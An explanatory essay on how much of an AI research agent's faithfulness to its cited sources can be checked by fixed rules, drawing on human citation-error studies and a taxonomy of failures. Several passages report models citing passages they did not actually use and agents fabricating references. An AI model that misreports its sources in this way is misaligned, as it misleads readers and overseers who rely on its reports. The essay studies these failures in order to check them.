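# How Much of a Research Agent's Faithfulness to Its Sources Can Be Checked Mechanically

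## What it means for a cited report to be faithful, and what a mechanical check is

An AI research agent is a system built around a language model that searches for sources, reads them, sometimes runs analyses, and writes a report on what it found. Most agents share a pipeline, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes as planning, execution and synthesis. The agent splits its objective into sub-tasks, carries them out with search engines, code and other tools, and then writes up the results with citations.

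The citations let a reader check the report, but checking is slow. Rasheed and colleagues argue that the main work is tracing which passage supports which sentence, and that this becomes the bottleneck once an agent can write a report in minutes. Anyone who oversees such agents therefore has a reason to automate the checking. A simple rule can do some of it, such as searching a file for a quoted phrase, but other parts require understanding what the report and the source mean. How much a simple rule can check depends on what we require of a citation and what we count as a check.

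Suppose an agent's report says "Melatonin helps adults fall asleep nine minutes faster" and cites an invented 2021 article by Okafor and Lind, "Melatonin and sleep onset in night-shift nurses". The article describes a trial and states, "Nurses who took melatonin fell asleep 9 minutes sooner, on average, than those who took a placebo." A statement and one source cited for it form a claim-citation pair, the unit that most checks examine. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, write the pair as (*c*, *p*), where *c* is the claim and *p* is the passage that the agent cites for it. They also distinguish whether the cited work exists from whether it supports the claim.

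### Support, reliance and truth

Even if the article exists, we can still ask whether it supports the sentence, whether the agent relied on it when writing the sentence, and whether melatonin really has that effect on adults. People use "faithful" for more than one of these, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage *P* with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" doesn't until someone works out from the context who "he" is and when he was 25, so the test applies to a paraphrase that fills in those details.

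Readers could disagree about whether the invented pair passes this test. Some would accept "According to Okafor and Lind, melatonin helps adults fall asleep nine minutes faster," since nurses are adults. A stricter reader would object that people who work nights are a special case. The definition allows both readings because it refers to a hearer and to a level of confidence that somebody has to choose. Trained people also disagree when they apply it. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators working from the same written guidelines agreed on 88% to 92% of their support ratings, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers also rated a small sample of conversational answers, and their agreement with the annotators was 78%. One dispute concerned a claim about the musician John Mayer. The source passage mostly calls him just "mayer", and the annotators accepted it as support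 but the researchers did not.

Reliance concerns how a sentence came to be written. A language model can answer from information it learned in training, then cite a retrieved source that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" If a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct. But the output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it and found a document to match. They therefore define a faithful citation as one where the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

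Even when a source supports a claim, whether the agent relied on that source matters to anyone who wants to know how far the agent's conclusions respond to evidence. An agent that writes first and cites afterwards might have written the same sentence about melatonin if the trial had found nothing. Reliance perhaps doesn't matter much to a reader who wants only some evidence for the claim.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Cited but Unused*. They took a value that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Reporting the false value showed that the model had used the passages, while repeating the original showed that it had drawn on its training. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from training,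 and in the four larger models nearly all of those claims still carried a citation. The models were small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and the rate for one of them rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates became more far-fetched. The experiment therefore shows that models sometimes cite passages they did not use, but it is a poor guide to how often current research agents do this.

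Another test examines the citation instead of the answer. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of a model's answer into a document that did not otherwise support it, then reran the question to see whether the citation would move to that document. The citation moved in up to 57% of cases when the model had originally retrieved the document but not cited it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, with a control that left out the planted words, and got 14% on the same set of questions and 3% to 15% across four sets. The two studies used different models and counting rules, so the gap does not show that the problem has shrunk. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, planting four words moved a citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from an article about Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman television episode.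 They also found that further training that rewarded only correct answers brought no clear improvement.

A check on support cannot detect post-rationalisation where the attached source agrees with the claim, because it tests only for agreement. Abbas and colleagues also found experimentally that a standard support classifier did no better than chance at separating claims drawn from training from the others. That result is weaker evidence than the logic, because the edited passages in their set-up contradicted the claims drawn from training. The classifier missed even that contradiction, although a plain search for the value would have exposed it. Ordinary, unedited sources contain no such contradiction. An agent's log can help a little, since an agent that never opened an article cannot have taken a finding from it during that run. If the log shows that the agent did open the article, we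 still don't know whether the agent relied on it.

Faithfulness in the ordinary sense is agreement between what a report states and what its sources, or the agent's own records, contain. Reliance requires more than this agreement, and truth is a separate matter. A sentence fully supported by the nurses' trial is still false if the trial's result was a fluke, and a sentence can be true even though the article it cites is about something else. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual truth to separate assessments of source quality.

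### What a pass proves

A deterministic check is a fixed rule, run by software, that gives the same verdict on the same input and establishes only one stated fact. If a program searches the saved text of the Okafor and Lind article for the string "9 minutes" and finds it, the pass proves only that the string occurs in that file, not that the nine minutes have anything to do with melatonin.

Rashkin and colleagues' main example shows that a text search can find a claim's number in the source without finding the evidence for the claim. The claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and the source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968. The source supports the claim, because subtracting the dates gives an age of 25. A search for "25" would also succeed, but it would match the day of the month on which Harrison was born.

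Questions that such checks can't answer require semantic judgement, which is a decision about meaning that a person or a model makes without a fixed rule to settle it. An example is deciding whether a trial on night-shift nurses supports a sentence about adults. Researchers call a language model or trained classifier that makes such decisions a model judge.

A model judge is also software, but its output can vary for the same input even when engineers fix the model's version and set its "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls randomness in the choice of words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. On a shared server,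 that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling at once, so one user's answer can change with other people's traffic. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times each at temperature zero on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. Individual verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge.

Engineers can make a judge repeatable. Thinking Machines describes how to arrange the arithmetic so that the server's load no longer affects it, and one of the three judges re-run in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) was already close to perfectly stable. But even a perfectly repeatable judge's verdict of "supported" proves only that the model returns "supported" for that input, not that the source supports the claim. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found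 two judges that were almost perfectly consistent from run to run yet favoured one of two answers because of its position. It notes that a judge that always picked the first answer would have a perfect score for consistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, describes its judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction".

Some rules that involve no model still depend on human judgement. A program that checks whether a cited work exists typically looks up the title in a database and computes its similarity to the nearest entry. Real references drop subtitles and contain typing errors, so the program cannot require identical strings, and someone has to choose a similarity threshold. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) accepts a match at 85%, subject to three safeguards that its authors added after looking at a pilot sample. *Higher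 Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) requires 90% for the title, 50% for the authors and an exact match on the first author's surname.

Each rule is fixed and repeatable, and a reference can pass one and fail the other. A pass proves only that some record scored above the threshold. Concluding that the reference is real relies on a decision people made in advance for every case. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* accordingly states that its labels "describe the outcome of the retrieval and matching procedure".

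Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, groups such approximate matching with exact matching as "code-based" grading, separate from grading by models and by people. This is a sensible way to sort checks by cost and speed, but it doesn't show that passing an approximate match proves something different from passing an exact one.

### Counting a check's errors

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It audits its own title-matching rule by hand on 115 citations. People judged 81 of the references fake and 34 real (calculated from the error counts and rates in the paper).

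| Similarity required | Fakes flagged | Fakes passed (misses) | Real references flagged (false alarms) | Real references passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57 | 24 | 1 | 33 |
| 90% | 73 | 8 | 3 | 31 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. At the 90% setting, the rule flagged 76 references, 73 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 96%. Recall is the share of faults that the check finds, which at this setting is 73 of 81, or 90%. The looser 80% setting has a precision of 98% but a recall of only 70%. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For the 90% setting, it is 0.93.

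The paper gives an F1 of 0.85 for the same setting. Both figures are correct, because the measures depend on whether the target is a real reference, as in the paper, or a fake, as in the calculation above. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise reports that its reference checker recognises real works with a precision of 100% and a recall of 88.9%. If fakes are the target, the same counts mean that the checker missed none and raised 17 false alarms. Faulty citations are the natural target when overseeing an agent, so a miss is a bad citation that gets through and a false alarm is a good one that someone has to check unnecessarily.

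Kappa measures agreement between two raters after allowing for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the 90% setting, the rule and the human auditors agreed on 104 of 115 references, or 90.4%. If the rule had placed its 76 flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 56.6%. Kappa is therefore (90.4 − 56.6) / (100 − 56.6), or 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

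Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if faults are rare. If two judges each flag five citations in a hundred and have two of those in common, they agree on 94 of the hundred. Kappa is only 0.37, because two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Goo and colleagues therefore also report agreement on the flagged items alone, which would be 0.40 in this example.

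Precision falls even further when fake references are rare. Seven in ten of the audited references were fake, far more than one would hope to find in a usable report. If the 90% rule kept the same error rates on 1,000 references, 20 of them fake, it would catch about 18 fakes and raise some 86 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be right. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate rests on three errors among 34 real references. According to Abbas and colleagues, if a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when precision exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). At one correct flag in six, a missed fake would have to be about five times as bad as a false alarm for flagging to be worthwhile.

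## How often human authors misreport their sources

The value of a citation checker's flags depends on how common citation errors are, and human authors make many. Researchers have measured these errors since 1985, mostly in medicine, and their results give a baseline for AI agents. An agent that misreports one source in ten may still be more accurate than the average journal article.

The medical literature distinguishes bibliographic errors, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, which are claims that misrepresent the source cited for them. "Quotation" here covers paraphrases as well as words in quotation marks.

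### How a study works

Researchers usually choose a few journals in their own specialty and draw references at random from the articles. They then compare each source with the claim it is cited for. Ideally, two people do this independently and then settle their disagreements. Of the 28 studies pooled in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), 25 drew their references at random, but only 15 used two or more independent raters.

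Checking citations against their sources is slow. Aaron Cumberledge, who co-wrote a study of general science journals, told Times Higher Education about a claim whose only reference was an old medical textbook of 1,000 pages. The book did support the claim, but finding the passage took a lot of effort.

Raters also have to decide how literally to read a sentence. Jergas and Baethge give the example of a claim that psychiatrists have long debated a topic, followed by several references. Read strictly, the claim needs a source stating that the debate has gone on for a long time. In an earlier study, Baethge and a colleague accepted papers that were just examples of the debate, and Jergas and Baethge believe that most other researchers were about as lenient.

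Most studies then grade each error. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim, because it contradicts the claim, is about something else or lacks the evidence. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, describes an article that cited a paper by Lowe for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, although Lowe's paper was about treatment and contained nothing on causes. In a minor error, the source still supports the main point. For example, another article reported that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) had no association with later cancer, when the source had found this only for breast cancer.

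Many studies have a further category, the secondary quotation, where an author cites a review for a result that the review took from another source. The claim may be correct, but the reader has to follow another reference to reach the evidence, and the review may have misreported it. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Of the 15 studies that Mogull analysed, four counted secondary quotations as errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them.

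### The medical estimates

In the largest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies from 14 countries, covering 32,074 quotations or references. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong.

| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
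| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The rates for the three types add up to more than 16.9% because each row pools a different set of studies.

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, and the prediction interval shows where the true rate in another, similar setting would probably lie. The prediction interval is so wide that "one in six" is a poor forecast for any particular journal. Mogull describes two studies of orthopaedic journals, with samples from 2007–8 and 2009, that found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The two journals that appeared in both studies had similar rates each time (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other). The gap between the studies therefore probably comes from the other journals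 each team chose.

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time. The estimated yearly change was almost exactly zero, though its confidence interval is consistent with the error rate falling from 16.9% to about 13%, or rising to about 20%, over ten years. Zhang and Abernethy (2024) report in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* that bibliographic errors have become less common since digital publishing and citation managers arrived. If so, software has helped authors identify their sources correctly but has not visibly helped them report what the sources contain.

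The errors also affect important points. Baethge and Jergas cite Baethge's 2020 study of psychiatric articles, in which 21% of the wrong quotations were rated highly important to the paper's message, 74% moderately important, and only 5% negligible.

Only seven of the 46 studies reported a kappa, which measures how well raters agree. The average was 0.73 (range 0.61 to 0.96), which is good agreement by the usual standards. But in the one study in the 2015 review that calculated kappa separately for minor errors, it was only 0.26. The rate of major errors is therefore probably more reliable than the rate of minor ones.

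### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5–32.4%). The fall to 16.9% comes almost entirely from a change in the denominator, so it is little evidence of progress.

Most of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. Mogull calls this a "mixed metric" and objects to presenting it as a percentage, since the two numbers count different things. For example, an article that lists 100 references and cites each 1.6 times on average contains 160 quotations. If 24 of them are wrong, the studies' method gives an error rate of 24%, but only 15% of the quotations are wrong.

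For their 2025 analysis, Baethge and Jergas divided the number of errors by the number of quotations wherever they could. For 22 of the 46 studies, they had only the number of references, so they estimated the number of quotations using the average from other studies, 1.56 per reference. When they recalculated the 28 studies from their 2015 analysis this way, the total error rate dropped from 25.4% to 17.0%.

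Mogull had already made a similar correction for 15 studies of original research articles. The studies found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24.1%. Four of them counted both references and quotations, and averaged 1.66 quotations per reference. Mogull used this ratio to estimate the missing quotation counts, which gave a total of 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5% (10.5–18.6%). This rate excludes secondary quotations where the data allowed, and Mogull puts those at a further 10.4%. About 65% of the errors left after this exclusion were major.

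The correction may go too far. It assumes that the researchers checked every quotation of each reference and counted every error, but some recorded only one result per reference. One study in Mogull's analysis checked only the first place where the article cited each source, so it checked as many quotations as references, and multiplying the number of references by 1.66 makes its error rate too low. Four others recorded only the most serious error for each reference. Mogull suspects that this makes the 14.5% slightly too high, but these studies also miss any other errors for the same reference, which lowers the rate when the denominator includes every quotation.

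The results are consistent with an overcorrection. In the 2025 analysis, the studies that estimated the number of quotations had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest. Baethge and Jergas take this as a sign that their overall figure is conservative. In the 2015 review, the six studies that counted quotations directly averaged 21.8%, with a very wide confidence interval. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but the true average could well be nearer one in five than one in six.

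Even researchers who study citation errors can get the denominator wrong. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, write that 25.4% of medical *articles* contained a quotation error, but the figure is a percentage of references. At that rate, an article with 50 references would contain about a dozen errors. A program that searched the cited work for the number would find it and miss the mistake.

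### Other fields

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25% of them. According to Times Higher Education, they drew the citations equally from five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*.

About half of the errors, 12.9% of all citations, involve claims that no outside reference could support. Smith and Cumberledge call these "impossible to substantiate". Cumberledge's example is a one-sentence methods section that says the authors used the same methods as another paper. The cited paper can't show whether they followed its methods exactly.

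A further 8.5% of citations were unsubstantiated: the source contradicted the claim, was unrelated to it or did not contain it. The remaining 3.6% had only minor errors. The unsubstantiated citations are the closest equivalent to the major errors in the medical studies, and their rate is close to the 8.0% found there, although the overall error rates of 25% and 16.9% are further apart.

Studies of single fields have found similar error rates. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Cobb and colleagues classified 81.2% of 3,347 citations in eight psychology journals as accurate. Cumberledge and two colleagues found that 24% of citations in five leading history journals did not support the claims attached to them, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are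 inaccurate*. The fields are hard to compare because each team set its own standard for what counted as a faulty citation.

In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed each of 2,648 authors, drawn from every discipline, a real passage citing that author's work and asked the same questions. Of these authors, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate varied from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. When asked about support, 6.5% of authors said their article was unrelated to the claim and 1.6% said it contradicted the claim. The total of 8.1% is again close to the medical rate for major errors.

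The agreement is encouraging, but only about 2% of authors replied to the 127,928 survey invitations that Wakeling and colleagues sent. Spam filters probably account for much of the low response rate, but authors with a grievance may also have been more willing to answer. Those who answered were fairly tolerant, however. Of the authors who thought the citing article oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate. One commented, "There's obviously more nuance than their statement but it's good enough."

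### Which errors are most common

Sarol and colleagues looked in more detail at what goes wrong in faulty citations. They chose 100 highly cited biomedical papers and collected 3,063 places where other articles cite them. Five life sciences students marked the claim in the citing article and the relevant evidence in the cited paper, then gave each citation one label. They judged 60.8% of the citations accurate, while 18.0% had a major error and 21.2% a minor one.

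| What is wrong | Grade | Citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unclear what the authors are citing the source for | Minor | 417 | 13.6% |
| The source is relevant but fails to substantiate the claim | Major | 243 | 7.9% |
| The source contains nothing relevant | Major | 217 | 7.1% |
| The claim oversimplifies or overgeneralises the findings | Minor | 111 | 3.6% |
| The source contradicts the claim | Major | 92 | 3.0% |
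| The source took the information from another work | Minor | 82 | 2.7% |
| A number or percentage is wrong | Minor | 38 | 1.2% |

The total error rate of 39.2% is more than twice the medical average, partly because Sarol and colleagues added a category of error, which is also the largest. It often applies when several references are grouped at the end of a sentence and a reader can't tell which one supports what. Without this category, the error rate is 25.6%. The sample is also unusual, consisting of famous papers and articles that cite them more than once, so 39.2% is not an estimate for biomedicine as a whole.

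The mix of errors is more informative than the total. Wrong numbers, the errors in the table that a program could most easily find by comparing two texts, make up 38 of the 1,200 errors, or about 3%. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because the students were supposed to record only the most serious fault in each citation, and wrong numbers ranked below oversimplification and all the major errors. Even so, most errors involve a mismatch between what the claim means and what the source establishes, or doubt about what the authors meant to cite.

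The labels are less certain than they look in a table. The students agreed little when they worked independently, with an average kappa of 0.18 in the first round and 0.31 in the second. Sarol and colleagues then had people reconcile or double-check the labels, and one annotator reviewed the whole collection. They note that separating an oversimplified claim from an unsubstantiated one takes some subjective judgement.

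Raters can agree more closely than this. In *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three experts in information science revised their guidelines over several rounds of practice, then labelled 1,444 citations from their own field and reached a kappa of 0.75 with six labels. Sarol and colleagues also think that specialists in each paper's topic could have improved agreement in their own study.

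Even when each study labels errors consistently, results from different studies may not be comparable. He and colleagues grade a wrongly reported value, such as a percentage, as a major error, while Sarol and colleagues grade a misquoted number as minor.

### What the studies leave out

None of the 46 studies in the 2025 meta-analysis reported how often authors made a claim that needed a citation and gave none. To measure this, researchers would have to decide which sentences in an article need a source, instead of starting from its existing references. Some respondents to Wakeling and colleagues' survey considered missing citations a bigger problem than misquotation. One said the main trouble was "not to be cited at all in a relevant article". An automatic checker that works through claim-citation pairs also misses uncited claims, since they never form a pair.

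Most studies also count only one error per quotation. The few that counted further errors found an average of 1.15 in each faulty quotation, so the omission is fairly small. It matters more for estimating how often a particular type of error occurs. Sarol and colleagues gave each citation a single label, as did He and colleagues, so less serious errors went unrecorded when a citation also contained a more serious one.

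In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge removed a reference from the denominator when it was so badly wrong that researchers could not find the source. This choice matters most for a comparison with AI, because a reference to a work that doesn't exist would have dropped out of the calculation instead of counting as an error. The rates for human authors are therefore a reasonable benchmark for how often an agent misreports real sources, but not for how often it invents them.

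## Sorting citation failures by the check that could catch them

Medical researchers grade a citation error by how badly it misrepresents the source. To automate checking, we also need to know what it takes to detect each kind of error, so the table below sorts thirteen kinds that way.

A rule settles a question when its output is the answer, such as whether a quoted string occurs in a file. When an innocent explanation remains, the rule can only flag a possible failure. For example, a figure that appears nowhere in the source may be wrong, or the agent may have calculated it correctly from other figures. The last column lists what a person or a model judge still has to decide.

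| Failure | What a rule can settle | What a rule can only flag | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Whether an identifier resolves and whether a given database holds a close match | A reference with no match, which may be fake or just missing from the database | Whether a hard-to-find work exists |
| Wrong bibliographic details | Whether the title, authors and year equal those in a given record | A mismatch, which may come from a preprint or another edition | Whether the reference and the record describe the same work |
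| Dead link | What the server returned when the program asked | A failed request, which may be temporary | Whether a page that has changed still contains the evidence |
| Retracted source | Whether a retraction database lists the work | Any citation of a listed work | Whether the report relies on the work or mentions it as retracted |
| Altered quotation | Whether the exact words occur in the saved text | A near match, which may come from a faulty PDF conversion | Whether a cut or a change alters the meaning |
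| Wrong figure | Whether the number occurs in the source | A number that does not occur | Whether the number measures what the claim says it does |
| Wrong entity | Whether the name occurs in the source | A name that does not occur | Whether the finding is about that entity, perhaps under another name |
| Reversed finding | Nothing about the direction of the finding | A negation in only one of the two texts | Whether claim and source agree on the direction |
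| Overgeneralised or over-narrow claim | Nothing about scope | Words such as "all", or a broad term that the source lacks | Whether the evidence covers the cases claimed |
| Partly supported claim | Nothing about support | A key term that the source lacks | Which parts of the claim the source backs |
| No support | Nothing about support | A source that shares few terms with the claim | Whether any passage backs the claim in other words |
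| Secondary source cited as primary | Whether a given passage contains a citation of its own | A supporting passage with such a citation | Whether the finding comes from the other work, and whether that matters |
| Missing citation | Whether a sentence has a citation | An uncited sentence that contains a figure or a date | Whether the sentence needs a source |

In the first five rows, a rule can check something close to what a reader would want to know. In the later rows, it mostly checks whether certain characters are present, while the reader wants to know something else.

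Some faults fit more than one row. A reference that combines a real title with another work's authors could count as fabricated or as wrong in its details. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as a fabrication, because no such work exists, but treats a wrong year or venue as an error in the details. Mixed cases are common enough to matter. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Ansari examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from the AI conference NeurIPS and classed 66% as total fabrications and 27% as references with partly corrupted details. Another 4% used a hijacked identifier and would pass a check that tests only whether the identifier resolves.

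The studies of human authors did not cover missing citations, but AI agents seem to omit citations often. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026) traced errors in reports by teams of agents to the agent that introduced them. Two of their four error types are output with no citation and output with insufficient citations. In one system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

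### VeriCite's nine error types

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify the ways a sentence can misrepresent a real source. Their dataset, VeriCite, contains 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning, of which 949 are wrong. They name nine types of error and divide eight of them by whether they require "semantic understanding".

| Type | What is wrong | Requires semantic understanding, according to Liu and colleagues | Citations |
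|---|---|---|---|
| Entity error | The claim changes a name, place or other specific term | No | 116 |
| Opposite | A positive finding becomes negative, or the reverse | No | 92 |
| Numeric error | The claim changes a key number | No | 85 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard scientific term | No | 47 |
| No evidence | The source contains nothing that supports the claim | Yes | 431 |
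| Over-generalisation | A specific finding becomes a broad claim | Yes | 74 |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow claim | Yes | 61 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | Yes | 25 |
| Other | The error fits none of the other types | Not classified | 18 |

A tortured phrase replaces a standard term with an odd paraphrase, such as "device getting to know" for "machine learning". The first table has no row for tortured phrases because the fault is in the report's own wording, and software with a list of known examples could find them without opening the source.

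The four types marked "No" make up 340 of the 949 errors, or 36%. This is a poor estimate of the share software could catch, because people made the errors by deliberately distorting correct citations, and the counts reflect how the dataset was built. Numeric errors, for example, are 9% of the errors in VeriCite but about 3% of the naturally occurring errors that Sarol and colleagues found in biomedical articles.

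### Do factual errors need understanding?

Liu and colleagues describe factual errors as relatively easy to detect. This is plausible for a reader who already has the right passage, and VeriCite supplies one with every claim. In their example of a numeric error, the passage reports side effects in 30% of participants and the claim reports 50%. A program that has the whole article must search it for "50%", and if the article contains many percentages, the program may well find that figure in an unrelated passage. It takes some understanding to choose the passage that the figure should have come from.

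A number search can fail even with the right passage. One VeriCite source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the claim is that the new dataset has 300 more. The true difference is 278, but neither number appears in the passage, so the search would flag both the correct claim and the wrong one. A program could do the subtraction, but something would first have to select the two numbers. Someone would also have to decide how much rounding to allow. One model that Liu and colleagues tested calculated 278 and then accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation".

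Reversed findings are even harder to catch. In a real case that Liu and colleagues took from Sarol and colleagues, an article stated that a protein called hACE2 was not observed in the gut of certain mice. The source reports that the protein was most abundant in the colon, compared with the rest of the gastrointestinal tract. A rule that looks for a negation in only one of the two texts would flag this pair, but such rules can easily go wrong. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes papers from research data and checks them with code. One of its checks treated a sentence stating that a result was *not* significant as a claim of significance, until Nguyen and Bagci fixed it.

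Many reversals contain no negation. Mogull describes an article stating that its subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with renal insufficiency, or poor kidney function. It cited a study of rats poisoned when young, whose renal insufficiency persisted after their blood lead had fallen to normal. The two texts share their main terms, and neither contains a "not". To see the contradiction, a reader has to realise that normal blood lead did not mean healthy kidneys in the rats.

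A single prefix can also reverse a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests model judges on a deliberately false claim that the Taylor series is "a finite sum of terms". The claim links to the website of a real calculus textbook. If the textbook calls the series infinite, a careless search for "finite" will find a match inside "infinite".

A word search can catch a swapped entity only if the wrong name is absent from the source. Another of the real cases is a claim that diabetic macular oedema is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. In the source, that statement is about diabetic retinopathy. Macular oedema is a complication of retinopathy, so an article about one will often mention the other, and the search would then pass the claim. If the source used the American spelling "edema", the search would flag even a correct claim.

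Liu and colleagues' split also does not match how well models perform. The models they tested did best on "no evidence", which supposedly requires understanding, and poorly on entity errors, which supposedly do not. Whether a simple rule can catch an error depends on whether the error introduces a word or number that the source lacks. Swapped entities and changed figures often do, but a reversal may not.

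### Severity and ease of detection

A serious error can be easier to find than a trivial one. Baethge and Jergas recount two examples that show this, both from one of the earliest studies of quotation errors, by De Lacey and two colleagues in 1985.

De Lacey and colleagues found what they rated a major citation error in a claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking. The cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. A search of them for "Korsakoff" would find nothing and flag the citation. The flag wouldn't prove an error, since a source might use another name for the condition or its scanned pages might contain no searchable text, but it would be a strong sign of one because authors rarely paraphrase a proper name. The search term matters too, since a search for "memory" might well have found a match and missed the error.

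The minor error was writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A search for "42" would pass the claim. Searching for "42 patients" would catch the mistake, but it would also flag a correct claim whose source had "42 people" or "forty-two patients".

Citation errors that are easy to detect aren't necessarily serious, so the number of flags is a poor guide to how misleading a report is. A checker may flag a dozen harmless differences in publication year and miss the one faulty citation that would change a reader's mind.

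### Citations that pass every rule

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They had examined the records of hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter provides no evidence about people who take opioids at home for chronic pain.

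In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter. Of the citing articles, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Leung and colleagues believe this citation pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' concerns about long-term treatment. Neither figure measures how many citations were wrong, since an article could omit the hospital setting without drawing a conclusion that depends on it. But Leung and colleagues report that some authors "grossly misrepresented" the letter's conclusions.

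Suppose someone asks an agent whether opioids are safe for chronic pain. The agent answers, "Addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics. Among 11,882 patients, there were only four well-documented cases," and cites the letter. The letter exists, the bibliographic details are correct, the link works and the journal has not retracted it. Both numbers appear in the letter, and the agent's first sentence is nearly identical to its title. A rule could flag the claim for omitting the letter's word "hospitalized", but any short claim omits most of its source's words.

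A model judge might also pass this citation if it saw only the claim and the letter. The sentences are close to what Porter and Jick wrote, but they mislead because they are used to answer a question about a different group of patients from the one in the letter. To detect this, the judge would also need the user's question or the rest of the report.

*Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* warns about the letter but makes an error like the one about the abscesses. It states that 439 authors had uncritically cited the letter as proof that addiction was rare in long-term opioid therapy. Leung and colleagues counted 439 articles, not authors, and their count covers claims about patients treated with opioids in general. The error is minor, and searching for the number would not catch it.

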